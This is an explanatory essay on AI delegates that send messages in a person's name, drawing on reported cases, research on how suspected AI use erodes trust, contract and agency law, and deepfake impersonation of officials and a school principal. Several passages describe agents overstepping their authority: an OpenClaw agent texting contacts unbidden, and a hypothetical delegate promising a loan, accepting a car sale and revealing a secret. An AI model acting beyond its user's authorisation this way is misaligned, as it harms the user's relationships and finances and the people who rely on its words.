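Ben would then have reason to doubt every message he received after Ana switched the delegate on, including any she wrote herself, because he couldn't tell which were hers. If the software kept a record, she could show him, though he might find it painful to go through months of messages and learn that the kindest were automatic. Without a record, even Ana may struggle to remember which ones she wrote.

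### Reported cases

The Star's *Sorry, Mom. You’re chatting with an AI agent, not your son*, a reprint of a March 2026 New York Times article about young programmers and their AI agents, describes one developer who had an agent talk to his parents. The article doesn't report that he deceived them, although the headline suggests that a mother was deceived.

Will Laverty, an 18-year-old who had moved from Australia to San Francisco a month earlier, had fallen behind on replying to friends and family who texted to ask what he was doing. He put his parents in a group chat with his AI agent, though this made him feel "kind of guilty". The agent tracked his life, so it already had his news and could pass it on "without me having to think". His parents may well have known it was an AI, since an agent in a group chat may be easier to recognise than one that writes from their son's own number.

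The Star reports no harm to the family, and Laverty's parents may have benefited, since they received news that he hadn't been sending them. A defender of delegates can fairly compare the agent's messages with the silence that preceded them. But unanswered texts can also prompt people to call home. If an agent answers those texts, parents could get more news of their son but have less contact with him. The article doesn't report whether this happened.

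In August 2026, a widely shared TikTok video described something closer to undisclosed impersonation. *‘This was not me’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a user called Jessica had a long exchange of messages with another user, Grey, about the health risks of melatonin, a sleep aid. Grey told her that she would check with her doctor. The next day, Jessica received a message from Grey's account saying that Grey hadn't written any of it, blaming an "AI messenger" and asking how to turn it off. *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?* (Miraflor, 2026) covers the same video, which had more than 860,000 views by then. It therefore does not independently confirm the account.

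TikTok does offer an AI that answers private messages. It announced the tool for businesses in November 2025, promising "natural, human-like conversation" (TikTok, 2025), and later renamed it Message Assistant. *About Message Assistant* (TikTok, 2026), a help page last updated in May, describes a limited test with verified business accounts in twelve countries, including the United States. The chatbot answers questions using information the business supplies. Staff can read the conversation as it happens, and customers who open the chat see a notice that they are messaging a virtual assistant.

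This description doesn't fit the story well. Grey would have needed a verified business account with the assistant switched on, and Jessica should have seen the notice. It is also unclear why a chatbot that answers questions about a company's products would promise to see a doctor. The product could have malfunctioned, or TikTok could have been testing something else. Grey may also have connected another program to her account, someone else may have had access to it, or the story may have been a joke. TikTok appears to have made no public statement about the video, and nobody has established that one of its features impersonated Grey.

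If the story is true, the damage seems to have been small. Jessica had already suspected something was wrong, and Grey corrected the mistake within a day and blamed the software. More worryingly, Grey might not have looked at her messages, and Jessica would then have gone on believing her friend was about to ask a doctor about melatonin.

Message Assistant's chatbot pauses when a member of staff replies by hand, but it can start again after three minutes without a message from the business. A person and an AI can therefore take turns in one conversation under one name. If a friend's AI delegate worked this way without a notice, a real remark from the friend would make the next automatic message more convincing.

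Viral stories about relationships that ended over AI-written texts are even weaker evidence. Usually only one partner tells the story, and nobody checks the messages. Even if the account is accurate, the cause is uncertain, because someone who has a chatbot write their love letters may already have been losing interest. The person who anonymously confessed to having ChatGPT "date my boyfriend" doesn't say whether he found out. Romance fraud has caused far more serious losses, but the fraudster intends to exploit the victim from the start.

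### Suspicion of people who wrote their own words

Researchers use the term "replicant effect" for the loss of trust that occurs when someone suspects AI involvement in a message. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reviews earlier studies that found this effect in chats, online dating and e-mail. Suspicion alone is enough to cause it, so it can harm people who have never used AI.

In a 2019 experiment, summarised in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether people trust Airbnb hosts less when their profiles are labelled as AI-written. People trusted the hosts about as much when every profile was labelled as AI-written as when every profile was labelled as human-written. When they saw a mixture of the two, they trusted the hosts with AI labels less. People apparently held AI use against a host only when other hosts seemed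 to have written their own profiles.

This gives some hope that the penalty might fade if everyone used AI, but people now receive a mixture of human and AI messages, mostly unlabelled. The experiment also concerned holiday rentals, where a guest can accept an AI-written profile as long as the flat is clean. Ben can't so easily judge Ana's apology separately from Ana herself.

In the smart-reply experiment, participants were poor at guessing whether their partners were using AI. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use can account for only about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in suspicion. The rest came from other factors, such as a partner's manner or a participant's general distrust of AI. Participants gave lower ratings to partners they suspected, even after Hohenstein and colleagues controlled for actual use.

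Participants may have disliked their partners before suspecting them of using AI, since they read a definition of smart replies only after the conversation. Some may then have suspected AI because their partner had been unpleasant. Either way, suspected partners who had written their own messages were not judged more favorably for it.

Zhu and Molnar's results for Alex's e-mail indicate that such doubt harms honest writers and still protects the undisclosed chatbot users who cause it. Compared with readers who knew the truth, readers unsure about the author would rate Alex 0.26 lower on the researchers' scale if Alex had written the e-mail without a chatbot, and 1.07 higher if Alex had used one.

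*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* notes that people often rely on misleading clues, such as wordiness or grammatical mistakes, to recognise AI, and examines whether the resulting distrust affects some social groups more than others. A friend who has always written long, careful messages could be suspected of using AI.

The worry also arises in dating. We Got This Covered's *Woman suspects the guy she’s dating texts her with ChatGPT* describes a woman who reportedly tested a man's texts because she doubted that he had written them. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does illustrate that a man who did write his own texts has no easy way to prove it. He may also be hurt that she checked.

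The effect isn't universal. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* reports that AI didn't change how people perceived texts. That may be because many texts are short and practical, so readers don't expect much effort in them. Readers expect more effort in an apology, and Khadpe and colleagues found that even labeling one as partly AI-assisted made its sender seem less warm.

If Wojtowicz and DeDeo are right, people will discount even sincere apologies once anyone can generate a good one. Szanton et al. (2025) cite some related evidence that high-profile apologies seem less valuable in a culture where apologies are commonplace. That research did not involve AI, and a public figure's apology is very different from a friend's.

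Ana could face such doubts too. If Ben finds out about the delegate and she spends an evening writing him an apology herself, he will know that her software could have written one just as good. She would probably do better to apologize in person.

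## What a delegate can do to the person it speaks for

The message to Ben can harm Ana even if he never asks who wrote it. He now sees her as a friend who answers a business plan with "Start again", and he expects 500 euros from her. A delegate can leave its user owing something as well as make them look bad, and Ana may find the debt harder to dismiss. Critics who worry that people lose control of how they appear usually have the insult in mind.

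### Answering for an assistant

Office workers ran into the reputational problem years before OpenClaw. *Artificial Intelligence and Impression Management* (Endacott and Leonardi, 2022) is a field study of people who used one of two AI scheduling tools, which could decide what to write to a user's contacts and then write it. The researchers compared users of the two products and drew their categories from what they found rather than testing a hypothesis.

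Some contacts transferred their impression of the assistant to the person it worked for. This evidence is valuable because the assistants acted autonomously for real people, whereas the experiments with Alex and John tested imaginary senders who had chosen to send the message. Endacott and Leonardi also describe "compartmentalization", a term that suggests other contacts kept their opinion of the software separate from their opinion of its user. A field study like this can establish that transfer happens at work, but it can't reliably measure how often.

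The tools saved users some scheduling, but users took on extra work trying to manage how they came across. They did this through practices that Endacott and Leonardi call interpretation, diplomacy and staging politeness.

In *Framing Use*, a post about her dissertation interviews, Endacott reports that users of such tools hoped to look technologically savvy and "on the cutting edge". Their contacts often found the tools rude or impersonal. Some took their use as an attempt to create distance, or as a sign that the meeting didn't matter much. Executive assistants took offence when they thought automation threatened their jobs.

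Users told Endacott that they could often change these interpretations by explaining that the tool would help both sides find a time, or by offering to arrange the meeting themselves if the contact disliked the tool. They told executive assistants how much they valued the work and that a small business couldn't afford to hire someone to do it.

All these repairs require the contact to know about the tool. Ana can't tell Ben that her delegate will benefit them both, or offer to step in if he doesn't like it, without revealing that it exists. By hiding the delegate, she avoids looking distant for using one, but she can't give the explanations that Endacott's users relied on. She can't smooth over "Start again" either, because she doesn't know that Ben has read it.

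Hiding the assistant also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what. Swanson (2020), in *Available to meet*, analysed an e-mail exchange that went wrong when an AI assistant was emulating a human, and called the problem "blinded agency". The parties act in circumstances the others can't see, and nobody is sure who is in charge of what. One failed exchange is weak evidence, but the description fits Ana and Ben well. If Ben asks Ana's account when he can expect the money, the delegate may answer "Soon!" although no human has decided anything.

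### What managers worry about

Managers seem to foresee some of the damage to their reputations. *Delegating (or not) to machines*, published by Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues in July 2026, reports four studies of how willing leaders are to let an AI talk to their staff. In the first, 206 US managers said they would use an AI assistant to collect staff feedback 44% of the time on average and would otherwise ask in person. About one in six wouldn't use it at all. When explaining why they might not use it, 53% of the managers mentioned showing that they cared and 28% mentioned keeping control.

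The researchers interpret the 44% as reluctance because it is significantly below 50%, but that benchmark is rather arbitrary. Managers who would hand over nearly half of these conversations are hardly avoiding the technology.

The subject of the conversation made a much larger difference. In the last study, 599 managers believed they were about to lead an online team and had to ask its members for their views on six topics. For each topic, they could call everyone themselves or have an automated assistant do it. They chose the assistant for 71% of the operational topics, such as deadlines, but only 31% of the sensitive ones, such as bullying. The team was fictitious, but the managers thought real people would receive the calls, so their choices are better evidence than statements about what they might do.

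Some of this reluctance is specific to AI. 302 managers imagined having an assistant handle routine messages to their teams. Those offered a human assistant said they would use one 49% of the time, compared with 41% for those offered an AI. The difference is modest and could be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. The managers expected to seem less caring if they used the AI, but not to have noticeably less control.

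Warmer wording made people slightly more willing to let an AI communicate for them. In another of the studies, 1,199 people imagined running a team of 20 and read an AI's reply to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Those who read a warm reply said they would use the AI for 32% of their communication, while those who read a detached one said 22%. Learning that they could fully customise the AI raised the share from 24% to 29%.

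However, Raveendhran and colleagues told participants in both experiments that staff would know they were dealing with an assistant. The managers therefore feared seeming uncaring if they used a delegate openly, and secrecy would remove much of the reason for that fear. A manager who would never openly send software to ask about bullying might do so if nobody could tell. None of the studies tested this uncomfortable implication of their results.

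The fear appears justified. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails* describes research in which employees judged a manager's message congratulating a team. Between 40% and 52% thought supervisors who relied heavily on AI were sincere, compared with 83% for supervisors who used it lightly. Those supervisors had used AI only to help with a message, not to handle the whole conversation.

### Five hundred messages, or one bad one

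The most widely reported accident with a personal delegate happened to Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who started using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first the agent sent him a news digest at 5.30 every morning. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, after he gave it access to iMessage it sent him and his wife over 500 messages and texted others of his contacts, apparently at random.

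Boyd said of OpenClaw, "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." He has since patched the code himself. The tool's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that it was "simply not done yet" and that he meant it for technically skilled people who understand the risks.

The report doesn't describe the messages' content or mention whether anyone thought Boyd had written them. A flood of texts looks like a malfunction or a hack, so although Boyd's contacts may have been annoyed that he ran such software, they had little reason to conclude that he disliked them. But one curt sentence in a normal conversation looks like the user's opinion, so a delegate that misjudges a single reply could hurt its user's reputation more than one that obviously malfunctions.

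Documented cases in which the content itself caused harm are harder to find. The closest involves Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California who told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents flirt on behalf of their users, and began screening possible dates. The profile praised his generosity with custom AI tools and promised "a midnight ride to watch the city lights". Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

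The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Luo had no matches, so the profile probably did him little harm. Visitors to a dating site for AI agents can also guess that agents wrote the profiles. But his case shows how easily a delegate can present someone in a way he wouldn't have chosen. Luo gave a broad instruction, and the agent filled in the rest with flattery.

A delegate can also harm its user by saying something true. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that took part in a group chat and had access to its user's calendar, preferences and commitments. Even without being hacked, Liv could reveal things the user hadn't meant to share in the course of helping. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), an evaluation of such software, gives the example of a user's home address, which belongs in a delivery form but not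 in a group conversation about a friend's birthday dinner.

Liv's group knew that the delegate was an AI, but if a hidden delegate reveals something, everyone thinks the user did. Suppose Carla tells her friend Ana in confidence that she is pregnant, and Ana's delegate mentions this when Ben asks why Carla isn't coming skiing. Carla will believe that Ana betrayed her, and if Ana denies it, Ben can show Carla the message. This example is invented, but it could happen without any malfunction, just by the delegate answering Ben's question.

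### When software makes a promise

A promise can have more serious consequences than an insult, because it may give the recipient a legal claim. Under the law of agency, one person, the agent, can make contracts for another, the principal. An agent has *actual authority* if the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to believe that the principal wants the thing done. *Apparent authority* depends instead on what the principal has led the other party to believe. A shop owner who puts an assistant behind the counter must usually honour the assistant's discounted sales, even after privately forbidding discounts, because customers can't know about the ban.

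These rules are hard to apply to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. A program has no reasonable beliefs about what Ana wants, so a court would have to ask what her instructions covered.

Apparent authority is also awkward to apply here, because it normally protects someone who believes that an agent has permission to act. Ben knows the principal but doesn't know that an agent is involved. Lawyers have long dealt with the reverse case, the undisclosed principal, where a person bargains with an agent without realising that the agent is acting for somebody else.

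A court could avoid this puzzle by treating the message as Ana's own act, performed with a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, adopted by every US state except New York, supports this approach. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody has looked at the terms. The drafters explained in their official comments that people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

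Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't fail merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

Together these statutes defeat the objection that no human agreed to the terms. Whether a particular message counts as Ana's still depends on what she set up, what she told the delegate to do and what Ben could reasonably believe. She made the program's texts look exactly like hers by connecting it to her own account, which is a strong reason to hold her to them. It is much harder to hold someone to a promise that a stranger sent after breaking into their account.

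### The airline that blamed its chatbot

One ruling shows how an adjudicator might react if Ana blamed the software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but linked to a page on the website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused to refund the difference between that price and the bereavement fare.

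Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, calls this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Nor did customers have to check one part of the site against another. With the bereavement discount, the flights would have cost 979.48 dollars, so the tribunal awarded

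1,630.36 − 979.48 = 650.88 dollars,

plus interest and fees. In effect, Moffatt got the discount that the chatbot had promised.

The decision carries limited weight. The legal scholar Steve Hedley, writing to a mailing list for specialists, called it low-level and said the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers it an incremental step beyond earlier law on the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools.

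Even so, the ruling suggests that blaming her delegate would be a poor defence for Ana. Ben also has less reason to check the message than Moffatt had, because he thinks Ana wrote it herself.

The two cases differ in other ways that help her. Air Canada's chatbot didn't impersonate anyone, and both sides accepted that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the speaker owed the listener a duty of care. The tribunal found that duty in the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, and a late birthday message creates no comparable duty. The chatbot had also misdescribed an existing policy, whereas Ana's delegate promised that she would do something in the future.

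The verdict on Ben's business plan is the part of the message to him that most resembles the chatbot's error. If the numbers do add up and he gives up a profitable idea, he has lost money by relying on a false statement. But Ana isn't his accountant, so he would struggle to show that she owed him professional care.

### The 500 euros

In a US court, Ben probably couldn't enforce the promised loan as a contract. American contract law generally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. The delegate offered Ben the money without asking for interest or anything else. Ana could also argue that she had only told it to keep up with her friends, which didn't authorize it to lend them money.

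Ben might do better with promissory estoppel. Under this rule, a court can enforce a promise without consideration if the person who made it should have expected the other to act on it, the other did act on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Suppose he pays a non-refundable deposit of 200 euros for a market stall because he is counting on the loan. A court that attributed the promise to Ana might order her to cover the 200 euros but not to lend him the 500. If he did not act on the offer, he has no such claim.

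The outcome could be different in continental Europe. Many legal systems there don't require consideration, so a court would pay more attention to whether Ana had agreed to the loan at all.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards. If Ana reads the promise and then answers Ben's thanks with "You're welcome", she has probably ratified it. The same reply wouldn't ratify it if she had no idea what he was thanking her for, because ratification requires her to know the important facts. Ben can't tell from the reply whether she knew. If he asks her account whether she is sure and the delegate answers "Of course!", he has even more reason to rely on the money, although Ana still hasn't decided anything.

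### A price for the car

People already use AI to bargain over cars. Reece (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on a man whose OpenClaw agent bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers by e-mail. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) describes CarEdge, a paid service whose AI contacts dealers from anonymous e-mail addresses and phone numbers and keeps the buyer's personal details private. Such an AI can negotiate a bad deal, but it can't damage the buyer's reputation with a dealer who doesn't know the buyer's name.

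Now imagine that Ben offers Ana 4,000 euros for her car, and her delegate replies, "Deal! It's yours." Similar cars sell for 5,000. This time each side has promised something, so consideration is no obstacle. The answer depends mostly on what Ana told the delegate and what Ben could reasonably believe. American law would probably treat the possibilities like this:

| Ana's instruction | Price accepted | Likely result |
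|---|---|---|
| Sell the car for at least 3,500 euros | 4,000 euros | Ana must sell, because the delegate followed her instruction |
| Sell the car, but not below 4,800 euros | 4,000 euros | Ana must probably sell, because Ben couldn't know about the limit |
| Keep up with my friends | 4,000 euros | Uncertain |
| Sell the car | 40 euros | Ana can probably refuse, because Ben should have noticed the mistake |

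The case closest to the original story is uncertain. Ana never put the car up for sale or asked a program to sell it, but Ben made a sensible offer and received a clear acceptance from her account. Ana might also avoid the sale on a formality, because most US states require a signed record for a sale of goods worth 500 dollars or more. An electronic message can count as a signed record, but she could argue that she never signed a text she hadn't seen.

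If the contract holds and Ana refuses to hand over the car, Ben can claim the extra cost of buying a similar one, 5,000 − 4,000 = 1,000 euros. A claim for misrepresentation would normally aim to put him where he would have been without the message, so if he had spent 60 euros on an inspection, he would get that back. How much Ana owes therefore depends on whether a court treats the delegate's reply as her acceptance or only as a misleading statement.

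The rules on electronic contracts give Ana less protection than they give Ben. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction. If Ben types 40,000 by mistake and Ana's delegate accepts without giving him a chance to correct it, he can cancel if he promptly reports the mistake and hasn't benefited from the deal. That rule doesn't help Ana if her own delegate makes the mistake.

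Ana may also have nobody to recover the loss from. A human agent who ignores instructions can owe the principal compensation, but software has no money. She would have to pursue its maker and prove that the product was at fault. In the AFP story about Luo, the AI researcher David Krueger asks whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user told it to. A broad instruction such as "keep up with my friends" lets the user and the maker blame each other.

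Stopping the message from going out would be much easier. As *Trust and Task Completion* observes, a delivered e-mail or a paid deposit is hard to take back. An agent should therefore ask before doing something its user hasn't clearly authorised, although one that asks about everything is useless. Requiring approval for messages about money is a good compromise. Ana's friends rarely ask her for loans or make offers for her car, so she could approve the replies to those messages herself and leave most of her correspondence to the delegate. This rule would have caught the 500 euros, though it wouldn't have softened "Start again".

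### What Ben may fairly expect

A court's answer wouldn't settle what Ana owes Ben as a friend. Ben wasn't careless in believing a plain promise from a friend's account, since almost anyone would have. Ana chose to install the delegate, saved time by using it, and could have limited what it could offer. If the promise costs one of them money, it seems fair that she should pay.

It doesn't follow that Ana must lend Ben the 500 euros. A promise normally binds people because they chose to make it, and she didn't choose to make this one. If she tells him the truth before he has spent anything or turned down other help, he has lost little more than a pleasant expectation. She owes him a prompt explanation and should repay what he spent because he trusted the message. If he lost his deposit on the stall, he could reasonably be angry if she refused to repay it on the legal ground that he had given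 nothing in return for the promise.

With the car, she may owe Ben less in fairness than in law. Even if he could legally hold her to 4,000 euros, a decent friend would probably let her off once he learned that a program had accepted his offer, as long as she paid for the inspection. A stranger who had answered an advertisement and then sold his old car would have a much better reason to insist.

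All of this assumes Ana explains what happened. She may prefer not to, because she would have to admit that software has been answering Ben. If she refuses the loan without explaining, he will think she breaks her promises. To protect both her reputation and her secret, she has to lend him the money and act as if the offer had been her idea.

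## Impersonation without the person's consent

Ana has a secret to protect because she switched the delegate on. If a stranger had broken into her account and used an AI to write to Ben, she would have little to be ashamed of and could tell him the truth. But she would first have to find out about the message, and Ben would have to believe her.

The stranger wrongs both Ben and Ana. Ben forgives somebody who never apologised, and he may go on to tell the stranger private things or send money. Ana gets the blame for "Start again", though she didn't even choose to use the software.

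The message affects how the harm is divided between the recipient and the person impersonated. If a fake Ana asks Ben for 300 euros and he pays, he loses the money but may think no worse of her once he learns the truth. If a fake Ana insults him and he quietly stops calling, her reputation suffers and she may never learn why. Recipients can also turn on the person they think they heard, as happened to a school principal in Maryland.

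### Calls in the names of two US officials

In mid-June 2025 someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. According to the State Department's warning to its diplomatic posts, quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails, and one received a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The voice was AI-generated, according to Reuters' *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025).

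The cable went out on 3 July and became public when The Washington Post reported on it a few days later. Fortune (2025), which carried the Associated Press story, notes that the cable did not identify the recipients, so it is unclear whether anyone believed the fake Rubio. The cable counts the people the impostor contacted, some of whom may have ignored the messages, so its count does not establish that diplomats were "tricked", as the Reuters headline puts it.

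The State Department saw no direct cyber threat to itself, but it warned that information held by outsiders could leak if the impostor compromised them. The risk to Rubio was that a foreign minister who believed the voicemail might attribute to him a request or opinion he had never expressed, and act on it before anyone could correct the mistake. This is conjecture, since no such incident is publicly known.

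A few weeks earlier, someone had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. SecurityWeek, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that senators, governors and business leaders had received texts and calls from a person who seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. According to The Independent's *Someone is impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff*, officials believed the caller might have used AI to imitate her. The messages did not come from her number, which gave recipients a clue that Ben would not have if a stranger wrote from Ana's own account.

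The Journal reported that some recipients grew suspicious when the caller asked things about President Trump that Wiles should have known, and that one did when the caller asked for a cash transfer. Personal knowledge exposed the impostor here, as it sometimes did in the experiments with friends. The White House confirmed an investigation, and Trump told reporters that nobody could impersonate Wiles.

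The stolen contacts probably mattered at least as much as the voice, because they gave the impostor people to call. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that FBI agents later briefed congressional staff on securing their phones. Senator Ron Wyden complained to the FBI that it was not recommending stronger protections that most phones already have.

On 15 May 2025, two weeks before the Journal's story, the FBI publicly warned of a campaign by impostors posing as senior US officials. On 19 December it announced that the campaign was continuing.

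### Fan mail from David Epstein

The public accounts of the Rubio and Wiles cases describe voicemails, calls and texts, but do not establish that an AI kept up a conversation by itself. An exchange in October 2026, described in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026), comes closer to showing this. Russ Poldrack, a neuroscientist who also writes about statistics, received an e-mail praising his book that appeared to come from the bestselling non-fiction writer David Epstein. The greeting, "Hi, Poldrack", struck him as odd, but the praise pleased him and he answered in earnest in case the message was real.

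The reply arrived overnight, and Poldrack wrote back in the morning. He was enjoying the conversation but had become fairly sure that no human was writing the replies. After the next message, he asked Epstein's office, which confirmed that the e-mails were not from Epstein and that numerous other authors had reported similar ones.

Poldrack also showed the exchange to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which found that the praise resembled the text on a book's back cover. Each reply flattered him, took up his points in order and ended with a single question. The messages contained nothing that only Epstein could have written. Claude concluded that the writer was an AI, or a person using one for every message, but added that none of this was proof.

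The impersonation is certain, because Epstein's office denied the messages, but it is less certain how much a human supervised the AI. The first two replies took about five and eight hours, and a later one took 40 minutes. Participants in Yan and colleagues' group chats had treated fast replies as a sign of AI, but an operator can delay an AI's replies, so the timing doesn't settle the question.

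The office advised Poldrack to stop responding. He kept replying out of curiosity, and eventually asked his correspondent directly whether he could do something for them. By then he knew the correspondent was not Epstein, so he had believed the supposed praise from Epstein for a day at most, and had doubted it for much of that time.

The letters cause problems for Epstein with more than one reader. An author who never checks may keep believing that he loved their book, and another may feel insulted when the friendly letters turn into a sales pitch. His staff have to answer the people who ask. If he ever writes to a stranger whose book he admires, that person now has a reason to ignore him.

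### The principal's voice

The clearest evidence of harm to a represented person comes from a recording. Listeners attributed an AI's words to a real person, the same mistake people make with a delegate that answers Ben's messages, although nobody conversed with the recording.

On 17 January 2024, an audio clip began to circulate in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. According to *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), one Instagram account with 261,000 followers posted the clip, angry callers overwhelmed the school's front desk, staff felt unsafe, and the school system removed Eiswert from his post. He also received threats, including a message that the world would be better off with him dead.

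Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never made the remarks. He suspected that they were AI-generated and that Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, was responsible. Eiswert had discussed with Darien not renewing his contract. According to The Baltimore Banner, police believed that Darien was retaliating for an investigation into payments he had made to a coach who was his roommate.

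He was right on both counts, but proving it took time. A forensic specialist found traces of AI-generated content in the clip and concluded that somebody had added background noise to make it more realistic. Police linked Darien to the e-mail account that had sent the clip to two teachers about half an hour before it appeared on social media. They charged him on 25 April, more than three months after the clip came out. Education Week (2024) reports that the school's community was meanwhile divided over whether the clip was real. Detectives needed nine months to get into Darien's phone, and later established that he had used a voice-cloning website and a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert.

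In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea, conceding that prosecutors could prove their case but not admitting guilt, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Eiswert, who had worked in the county's schools for 27 years, now runs a middle school elsewhere in the county. He said he was slowly rebuilding his career but that "this experience will never leave me".

### What the loss figures count

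The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the latest official count of internet crime in the United States. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and for 2025 it includes the label "AI related".

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | All losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 million | 4,356 | $632 million |
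| Business e-mail fraud | 24,768 | $3,047 million | 135 | $30 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7 million |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20,877 million | 22,364 | $893 million |

The $893 million total covers losses from all complaints that refer to AI, whatever the AI did, so it doesn't measure losses from AI impersonation alone. About 71% of the money was lost to investment fraud, in which criminals may clone a celebrity's voice but may also generate chat messages from an invented adviser. The total could also include savings lost to a bogus "AI trading" scheme that used no AI.

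The number can also be too low, because people can only mention AI if they suspect it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. The report's breakdown of AI-related crime is also incomplete. Its categories add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, so the figures for single categories may be too low.

"Distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and may imitate their voice, are the closest category to the impersonation of a friend. Victims reported losing over $5 million to them in 2025. Government impersonation is closest to the Rubio case, but only 260 of its 32,424 complaints mentioned AI, and the category includes people who claim to work for an agency without posing as a particular official.

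The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes a larger figure that separates AI from other methods even less. In 2025, it received over a million reports of impostor scams, with reported losses of $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. But almost $1 billion of that was lost to impostors posing as businesses, and about $920 million to impostors posing as government bodies. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to fake messages about unpaid road tolls. These messages harm recipients but don't impersonate a real person.

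The FTC does not report how much of the $3.5 billion involved AI. Adding the FBI's figures to it could count some losses twice, because a victim can report the same fraud to both agencies.

Neither agency measures the harm to the person being impersonated. Both add up the money lost, usually as reported by the people who paid it. Eiswert lost his job, his sense of safety and much of his reputation, but he didn't send any money to a criminal. Epstein's office could file a complaint about the fake e-mails but would have no financial loss to report. The impersonated person may also never learn of the messages. Some might file a complaint under harassment, which had 763 AI-related complaints, or identity theft, which had 460, but the FBI doesn't report how many of those came from people whom an AI had impersonated. The harm to Ben is therefore hard to isolate in the statistics, and the recorded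 harm to Ana is close to zero because of what the agencies count.

### What the law offers each victim

If a stranger poses as Ana and tricks Ben into giving him money, that is fraud, with or without AI. Ben can go to the police and, if he can find the culprit, sue to get the money back. Posing as a federal officer and acting as one is also a federal crime in the United States, and that law would cover the people behind the Rubio and Wiles messages.

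The FTC can also use its 2024 Impersonation Rule to ask federal courts for civil penalties and consumer refunds. It has brought about a dozen cases under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers. The rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses, so it would not cover a fake Ana. In 2024 the agency proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals, but in June 2026 it still described the rule as covering governments and businesses.

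She would need other laws for her own claim. American states commonly recognise a right of publicity. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes it as protection against unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness or voice. That right suits an actor whose cloned voice is used to sell cars, but it fits Eiswert's case badly because Darien wasn't selling anything. More and more states are adding civil and criminal liability for AI replicas of real people, and some, including New York and New Hampshire, have separate rules for political communications.

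Defamation law comes closer to Ana's complaint. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered quotations that a psychoanalyst said a journalist had made up. The court recognised that an invented quotation can injure its supposed speaker by attributing a false factual claim to them, such as a confession, or by making them look bad through its manner or the mere fact that they seem to have said it. These two injuries match the difference between a message's words and its tone. Defamation law is less help when the invented words are flattering, since Epstein would struggle to show that praise for a statistics book attributed to him had damaged his reputation.

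California's broader statute against online impersonation covers anyone who credibly poses as another real person by electronic means, without consent and in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. It can apply to a plain text message because it doesn't require a cloned voice or face. Anyone who suffers a loss can sue.

In Europe, Ana could also turn to data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats information about an identifiable person as personal data, even if it is false, and allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The regulation could help her if somebody trained an AI on her private messages, though she would still have to prove the damage.

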